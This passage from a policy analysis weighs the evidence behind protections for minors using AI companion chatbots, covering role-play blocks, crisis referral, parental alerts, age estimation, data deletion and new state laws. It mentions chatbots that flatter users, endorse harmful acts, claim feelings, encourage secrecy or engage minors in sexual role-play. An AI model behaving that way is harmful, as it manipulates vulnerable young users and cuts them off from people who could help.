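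The remedies fit the evidence less well. On 15 June 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced plans to restrict romantic companion chatbots to adults. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcome the government's attention to AI but argue that young people have bigger worries about it than romantic chatbots. A ban on romantic products could reduce sexual role-play, but it would miss many distressed users. In the American survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation, 69 per cent of the young people who had used generative AI for their mental health used tools not made for that purpose.

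In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) urges politicians to avoid a moral panic and counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, objects mainly to bills that extend age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media to chatbots. That objection could be right even if the danger is real. Ambrose also supports targeted safeguards against "documented harms", and so accepts that some of the concern has a factual basis.

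The alarm about chatbots resembles a technopanic, but it is better founded than the MySpace scare was. The warnings in 2006 were about a kind of offender who rarely appeared in police files, whereas testers can reproduce the chatbot replies that people warn about today, and companies can find them in their own records. People mostly exaggerate how common the harm is and how certain its cause is. On this evidence, the alarm as a whole is not a panic, though some of its best-known claims are wrong.

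### Safer than a stranger, or worse?

Whether a chatbot does harm depends on what the user would have done without it, as Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* A lonely 15-year-old might otherwise have talked to a friend, to nobody, or to an adult stranger.

Chatbots look safest when compared with strangers children meet online. A chatbot has no sexual motive and cannot arrange to meet anyone. Some of the gay and questioning boys in the early arrest files had gone online with questions about sexuality, and Wolak and colleagues note that worries about confidentiality can stop such boys from asking adults they trust. A well-behaved chatbot could have answered their questions without putting them in touch with a man who wanted sex. Chatbots may also suit teenagers who expect other people to ridicule them. One told researchers at Hopelab that "real people are mean and judging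 and AI isn't", according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

This argument holds only if the chatbot replaces the stranger. A teenager could easily talk to both, and no study has tested whether young people who use companions have less contact with adults they meet online.

One argument that chatbots are worse is that young people have less reason to stop talking to them. Most young people who received an unwanted solicitation blocked the sender or left because they disliked the message. A pleasant, agreeable companion gives them no such reason to leave, and it never gets bored or finds someone else. It may also take the place of better help. The Jed Foundation reports that about a third of the young people who used generative AI for their mental health had no other source of support, and about a third said it had not prompted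 them to seek professional care.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different harms. A chatbot clearly poses less risk of sexual assault than a predatory adult. But it could do more harm, through dependence or a badly handled crisis, than a stranger whom the user would soon have blocked.

Several researchers think social media is a closer comparison than strangers. The psychologist Jean Twenge told senators that companion apps worried her even more than social media did, though she acknowledged there was less research on AI. At the same hearing, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky said that children are wired to attach to other humans and that companions exploit this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue on the website After Babel that governments let social media companies experiment on children until the products were too embedded to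 remove, and that companions are still new enough for governments to avoid repeating the mistake. Bernstein makes a similar argument about timing, but accepts that early rules could restrict benefits nobody has discovered yet.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) draws three lessons from social media policy: companies' voluntary commitments largely failed, scientific evidence alone could not produce timely solutions, and a lack of public data delayed action. These lessons concern companies and governments, so they carry over more easily than findings about injury. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* treats companions as a public health problem like excessive screen time, but acknowledges that scientists still debate the evidence on screens. Findings about social media must also meet the same four conditions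 as findings about strangers. Bullying by classmates, for example, has no direct equivalent in a private conversation with a chatbot.

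## Which protective designs the evidence supports

Companies and lawmakers have begun to change chatbots for minors. Character.AI stopped offering under-18s open-ended chat in November 2025, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. California and New York have each passed two laws on companion chatbots. Judging any of these safeguards requires knowing how it works, which finding supports it, whether anyone has tested it on chatbots, and what young users give up because of it.

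### Blocking sexual and romantic role-play

A company can train its model to refuse sexual role-play, add an instruction to every teenager's account, or have a second program check each reply before the user sees it. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid first-person sexual role-play even when it is not explicit, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) extends the ban to romantic language, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the ban covers terms of endearment.

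There is direct evidence that a block on sexual role-play can work. In 2025, testers posing as minors got several chatbots to engage in it, and in 2026 ChatGPT refused. It is still unclear how such role-play affects minors, but the block is worth having because a 13-year-old loses very little when a chatbot declines.

The case for blocking romance is weaker. Half the victims in the early arrest files loved the offender or felt close to him, but he was using romance to get sex, a motive a chatbot does not have. Banning romance would mainly limit attachment. It would also have a bigger downside, because some teenagers write love stories with chatbots for fun.

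Both blocks can be too broad. A crude filter might block a gay teenager's questions about sexuality and leave him to ask strangers online. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggested "soft stops" instead of abrupt refusals. A chatbot could decline to act out a scene and still answer the question behind it.

California's first law, SB 243, covered only part of this. For users known to be minors, it required companies to prevent sexually explicit images and messages telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds romantic role-play to the replies companies must take reasonable measures to prevent.

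### A less relational style

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents felt closer to a chatbot that wrote like a devoted friend than to a plainer one. A company can therefore reduce closeness, at least at first, by changing its chatbot's wording. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues that "might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it". Under the new rules, ChatGPT should not suggest to teenagers that it has feelings.

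Teenagers can still make it warmer, though. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenage account had settings for a "friendly" style and for more warmth and enthusiasm, even with parental controls active. The experiment did not separate the effect of warmth from that of claiming feelings, so these settings may undo some of the benefit.

Flattery is a separate problem, because a chatbot can flatter users without claiming to care about them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises research by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, so a company that reduces flattery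 may lose users.

Neugnot-Cerioli argues that the stakes are higher for adolescents, who learn to change their minds and repair friendships through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection by their peers. This argument rests on developmental research and consultations with experts. The Stanford experiment supports it only for a single conversation, not for years of conversations.

New York's new law goes furthest in restricting how companions talk. From 1 January 2027, a companion may not suggest to a minor that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child, and it may not use flattery or encourage secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

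The older research most strongly supports the rule on secrecy, because secrecy hid grooming from the victims' friends and parents. A chatbot that advises a teenager to hide something from everyone also keeps friends and parents from helping, even though it has no motive for doing so. The rule has few drawbacks if it still lets a chatbot answer a private question without urging the user to tell a parent.

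The other bans are harder to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a pupil that her essay is good might be flattery or accurate feedback. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the law also prohibits replies that imply a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure, which could cause trouble for a tutoring chatbot.

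### Memory, notifications and time limits

A companion's memory keeps the relationship going, its notifications prompt the user to return, and its conversations have no built-in end. A June 2026 version of SB 1119 addressed all three. It would have required companies to delete each conversation within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to lasting memory. It would also have limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day in total, and banned notifications during certain hours. The law as passed keeps limits on time, memory and notifications as default settings that only a parent can change.

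Grooming often depended on repeated contact over weeks, which supports limiting chatbot features that sustain a relationship, such as memory. But in grooming, an adult used that contact to carry out a plan, and a chatbot's memory also has ordinary uses, such as keeping track of what a pupil has already learnt. Heavier users were lonelier in the four-week ChatGPT trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign memory or time spent using the chatbot, so the trial can't show that limiting either would help.

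A two-hour limit would not affect most teenagers if, as OpenAI says, they average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. In Surgo Health's survey, the heaviest users included both keen learners and emotionally vulnerable young people. A strict timer could also end a conversation just as the user mentions suicide, so it would need an exception for emergencies.

Memory limits can also conflict with crisis detection. The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* judged risk by patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. A chatbot whose memory is erased after two days might treat the fifth such reference as the first. A company could avoid this by keeping a short safety record that the companion's persona cannot use, though it would have to protect that record.

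### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are easy to add, and lawmakers turned to them early. SB 243 requires one at least every three hours during a continuing conversation with a known minor, along with a suggestion to take a break. New York's earlier companion law also requires disclaimers that the chatbot is not human, according to WSKG (2025). ChatGPT for Teens identifies itself as AI throughout and encourages breaks.

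Few teenagers would see a reminder, shown after three hours, that they are talking to software. Those who did would probably know this already, and knowing it does little to prevent attachment. A reminder is more likely to help a seven-year-old who thinks a talking toy is alive, but the rules for chatbots are mostly written for older users.

A suggestion to take a break interrupts the conversation instead of telling users something they already know. The experiment by Kim and colleagues did not test either kind of message on its own.

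### Detecting a crisis and referring users to people

Crisis detection programs look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what the user writes. The chatbot can then give the number of a crisis line or encourage the user to contact someone they trust. SB 243 requires companies to have such a procedure for users of any age and to report on it to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027.

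Many distressed minors confide in a chatbot without telling anyone else, so it may be the only place where signs of a crisis appear. A message shown in response to those signs would reach users whose behaviour suggests they need it. The best comparison from the older research is the trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar app, where warnings to users whose behaviour marked them as high-risk reduced rule violations by and against women.

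The Japanese warnings lost their effect with repetition, and repeated hotline numbers may too. If ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, the problem was not a lack of referrals. When earlier referrals have failed, a company should respond differently, such as by offering to connect the user to a person.

The tests that found products failing to refer users to help did not measure whether teenagers call a hotline when they see its number. Crisis detectors also raise false alarms. A pupil writing about *Romeo and Juliet* may get a crisis message, which is a minor nuisance unless the company also alerts her parents.

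### Parental alerts and controls

Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can set quiet hours, turn off voice mode and image generation, and manage saved memories, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI also sends alerts in some high-risk situations, although testers received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

Parents and experts disagree about when an alert should go to parents. In the main part of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, eight parents and 13 experts in child development read conversations between young people and Character.AI chatbots. Parents often treated a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark as high risk, and they also wanted to hear about sex, drugs and bullying. Experts preferred to involve parents only in a crisis.

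The experts worried that surveillance would damage trust. The study cites earlier research in which 76 per cent of children's reviews of parental control apps gave the lowest rating. Annoyed children are the most likely to write a review, so most children may not feel that strongly. But a teenager who expects a chatbot to report to their parents can switch to one that doesn't.

Unsupportive homes are the more serious problem for parental alerts. Maltreatment at home was common among the young people who later suffered online abuse, so the children who most need protection are more likely than others to have a parent who might punish them for asking for help, or who is the cause of the crisis. An alert could also reveal a teenager's sexuality to a hostile family. But most parents are not dangerous, and a parent who knows a child is planning suicide can stay with the child and remove the means.

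That trade-off favours narrow alerts, and California narrowed its bill before passing it. The June version of SB 1119 required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harms including severe psychological harm and financial loss. The law as passed requires notice when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows that the child has self-harmed. Letting a teenager name another trusted adult to receive the alert would reduce the danger further.

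### Age assurance and its errors

A company can apply teenage settings only if it knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI uses a model to estimate users' ages instead of verifying them. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, what they talk about and the age they give. Anyone estimated to be under 18 automatically gets the teenage version.

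Every such model makes two kinds of mistake, and their number depends partly on how many users are minors. Suppose a model correctly flags 90 per cent of minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any company's model. For services with a million users each, the results would be:

| | General chatbot, 15% minors | Adult companion app, 2% minors |
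|---|---:|---:|
| Minors flagged | 135,000 | 18,000 |
| Minors missed | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 42,500 | 49,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 24% | 73% |

The model's accuracy for each age group is the same on both services, but nearly three in four of the people it flags as minors on the companion app are adults. Adults so outnumber minors there that even a small error rate means many adults are flagged by mistake.

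The company could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. If the model then flagged 1 per cent of adults and 70 per cent of minors, the general chatbot would wrongly restrict 8,500 adults and miss 45,000 minors. The right balance depends on what happens to the people it flags. The company can flag people readily if a wrongly flagged adult just gets a slightly less flirtatious chatbot, but less readily if that adult must upload a passport or lose the account.

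In product tests, ChatGPT never moved adult-registered accounts to the teenage version. Australia's social media rule led to fewer children's accounts but little change in use.

Lawmakers have tried to limit how much personal data age checks require. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will make companies use several methods, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and delete users' age data after verification. California's law relies on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store sends to the app. The app can then learn, for example, that a user is under 13 without seeing a document, but a child who borrows a parent's phone may count as an adult.

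Some safeguards avoid the problem of misclassifying users by age because they can apply to everyone. Adults in a crisis also need a referral, and they too are better off if a chatbot doesn't encourage them to hide things. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 1119 let companies apply many of the child protections to all users. A company that did so would never misclassify anyone when applying those protections, though adults would object if it also restricted sexual role-play or imposed time limits.

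### Excluding minors

Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI called its measures "more conservative than our peers" when it ended open-ended chat for minors. Excluding minors prevents every harm a product could do to them, if they actually stop using it and don't switch to something worse.

Neither condition is safe to assume. Most Australian children excluded from social media kept using it. A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can confide in a general-purpose chatbot, or claim to be an adult on another companion app and get no teenage protections. Ending a companion abruptly may also hurt an isolated user who has become attached to it. A company could reduce that risk by giving notice and pointing the user to people who can help.

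The case for excluding minors is strongest for apps that sell romance or sex, which offer them little that a safer chatbot could not. It is weak for general-purpose chatbots, which millions of minors use for schoolwork, but rules aimed at the romance and sex apps can easily cover these too. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept a companion chatbot from children if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions. Since almost any chatbot will sometimes fail, a cautious company might have excluded minors altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and promised to work on another that would let young people use AI safely.

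### What happens to the conversations afterwards

Character.AI also kept minors' conversations after it stopped letting minors chat. It stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and people often talked to its characters for weeks or months. After the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it put this archive up for auction with the rest of the business.

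Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the archive up for auction included chats from 2.1 million minors. The only bidder Character.AI had disclosed was a company set up a day before Character.AI chose it. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the auction lacked meaningful safeguards for users' private conversations.

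In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its auction with a bid of more than $32 million, though the court still has to approve the sale. According to its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will continue and user data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Excluding them would meet the main objection. But the minors' chats would remain sensitive for as long as anyone kept a copy, so protecting minors also depends on deleting the chats.

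The dispute shows that a company's promises about data are weak protection, since a company in financial trouble may have little else to sell. Deleting data is safer because the company can then no longer sell, leak or lose it. Keeping less data could also reduce the risk of blackmail. In the older research, young people found threats to share a sexual image especially distressing, and a blackmailer could make similar threats with a stolen record of a teenager's confessions.

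Rapid deletion also destroys evidence. The public knows what chatbots wrote to Setzer and Raine because someone had kept the conversations. Under a 48-hour rule, a grieving family might find nothing. Researchers also need records to measure how often chatbots fail minors. A company could delete most conversations quickly while letting users or their families keep a copy and giving researchers a small sample with the names removed.

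### What the laws require

Some of the rules require only a warning and a referral, while others regulate the chatbot's style or bar minors completely.

| Rule | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Crisis procedure for all users; for known minors, AI reminders and limits on sexual content | In force since January 2026, but SB 1119 removes the duties specific to minors |
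| California, SB 1119 | Risk assessments, audits, crisis support, parental notice, and default limits on time, memory and notifications | Signed on 10 September 2026; duties begin on 1 July 2027 |
| New York, 2025 law | Disclaimers that a companion is not human; crisis referrals | In force since November 2025 |
| New York, 2026 law | Ban on a dozen "unsafe" features for minors; age assurance | Signed on 28 October 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
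| United States, GUARD Act | Would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification | Proposal |
| Australia, industry codes | Keep sexual and self-harm material from minors, with age checks for riskier services | In force since March 2026 |

California requires companies to assess risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and independent auditors check their compliance. These assessments can catch dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee. But according to CalMatters (2026), audit reports that the attorney general obtains remain confidential, so outside researchers may learn little from them. New York instead lists forbidden behaviour, and outside testers can check for it by talking to the chatbot.

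Enforcement differs as well. In New York, the attorney general can sue, and a court can order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data. California also lets families sue if a child suffers actual harm, but a family would have to show that the violation caused the harm, a question the existing suits have not settled.

Congress has not agreed on a national rule. The House passed a package of child-safety bills in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, covering chatbots and addictive design, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

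Courts may change products before Congress does. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Her lawyers challenged the products' design, including features that keep people scrolling, rather than other users' posts. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic.

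The Los Angeles verdict gives companies a financial reason to reconsider notifications and other features that prolong use, but it doesn't bind courts hearing chatbot cases. Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot, because its warmth and flattery exist only in its words, while endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain. Judge Conway distinguished Character.AI's design from the ideas it expressed, and later courts will have to decide whether a manipulative reply counts as design or as an expressed idea.

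### Privacy, speech and access

The privacy objection is that protecting minors means collecting more information about everyone. Age checks may require a face scan or an identity document, and crisis detection requires software to read intimate conversations. Companies correctly reply that they already process every message to answer it, but a check for danger creates a new and sensitive record, such as a note that a user may be suicidal. Deleting age data after use, as New York requires, partly answers the objection, and the same rule could apply to safety records once a crisis has passed.

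Free speech is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She argued that the bill would also have covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and could have violated the First Amendment (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Less than a month earlier, she had signed the ban on unsafe companion features.

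The two decisions are compatible because the companion law applies only to conversations with minors, while the vetoed bill covered every generative AI system. The companion law may still be challenged in court. Its ban on telling a child that a chatbot is human is easier to defend because it resembles a rule against deceiving customers. A court might reject the ban on replies framed as the chatbot's opinions, which comes closer to regulating ideas, and uphold the rest.

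Some object that strict rules will keep minors from using helpful tools. The Business Council of New York State said the state's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council represents businesses that would have to comply, but the worry is reasonable because a company that can't tell what counts as flattery may find it safest to exclude everyone under 18, as Character.AI did for other reasons.

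Clearer wording would help more than weaker rules. A law can forbid chatbots from engaging in sexual role-play with minors without restricting their help with algebra homework. OpenAI supported SB 1119 and said that it combines strong protections with continued access to useful tools (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). But a large company's support is weak evidence that a law is well designed, because large companies can afford audits that small competitors cannot.

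Ambrose prefers transparency, industry standards, parental controls and safeguards against specific harms. Specific safeguards fit the evidence well, but parental controls help least when a teenager's parents are absent or hostile. Voluntary standards also let companies choose what the standards cover. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies have lobbied for state rules that exempt some of their main products. Rules that exempt general-purpose chatbots would fail to cover many of the teenagers who confide in a chatbot.

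### How well the evidence supports each design

In the table, "direct evidence" means that a test or experiment on chatbots found the design's intended immediate effect, though that effect may not prevent harm. "Analogy" means that the support comes from research on online strangers or other products. "Untested" means that no trial or product test discussed above measured the design's effect on minors and no close analogy supports it.

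| Design | Grade | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sexual role-play | Supported by direct evidence | ChatGPT refused it in tests | May block honest questions about sex |
| Less relational style | Supported by direct evidence | Adolescents felt less close to a plainer chatbot; effect on reliance unknown | May seem cold or less helpful |
| Blocking romantic role-play | Supported by analogy | Romance deepened attachment in grooming cases | Restricts harmless fiction |
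| No encouragement of secrecy | Supported by analogy | Secrecy kept victims from getting help | Small, if private questions remain possible |
| Crisis detection and referral | Supported by analogy | Warnings to high-risk users worked on a Japanese app | False alarms; messages may lose effect |
| Age assurance | Supported by analogy, weakly | Australia's rule reduced children's accounts | Personal data; adults wrongly restricted |
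| Short storage of conversations | Supported by analogy | Losing control of private images caused severe distress | Destroys evidence of harm |
| Limits on memory, notifications and time | Untested | Heavy use goes with loneliness, but the cause is unclear | Loses continuity; may cut off a user in crisis |
| Reminders that the chatbot is a machine | Untested | Knowing whom they were talking to did not protect grooming victims | Small, but may upset isolated users |
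| Parental alerts and controls | Untested | Could end dangerous secrecy, but only if a parent helps | Loss of trust; danger in hostile homes |
| Excluding minors | Untested | Most Australian children stayed on social media despite their exclusion | Loses benefits; may push users to less safe products |
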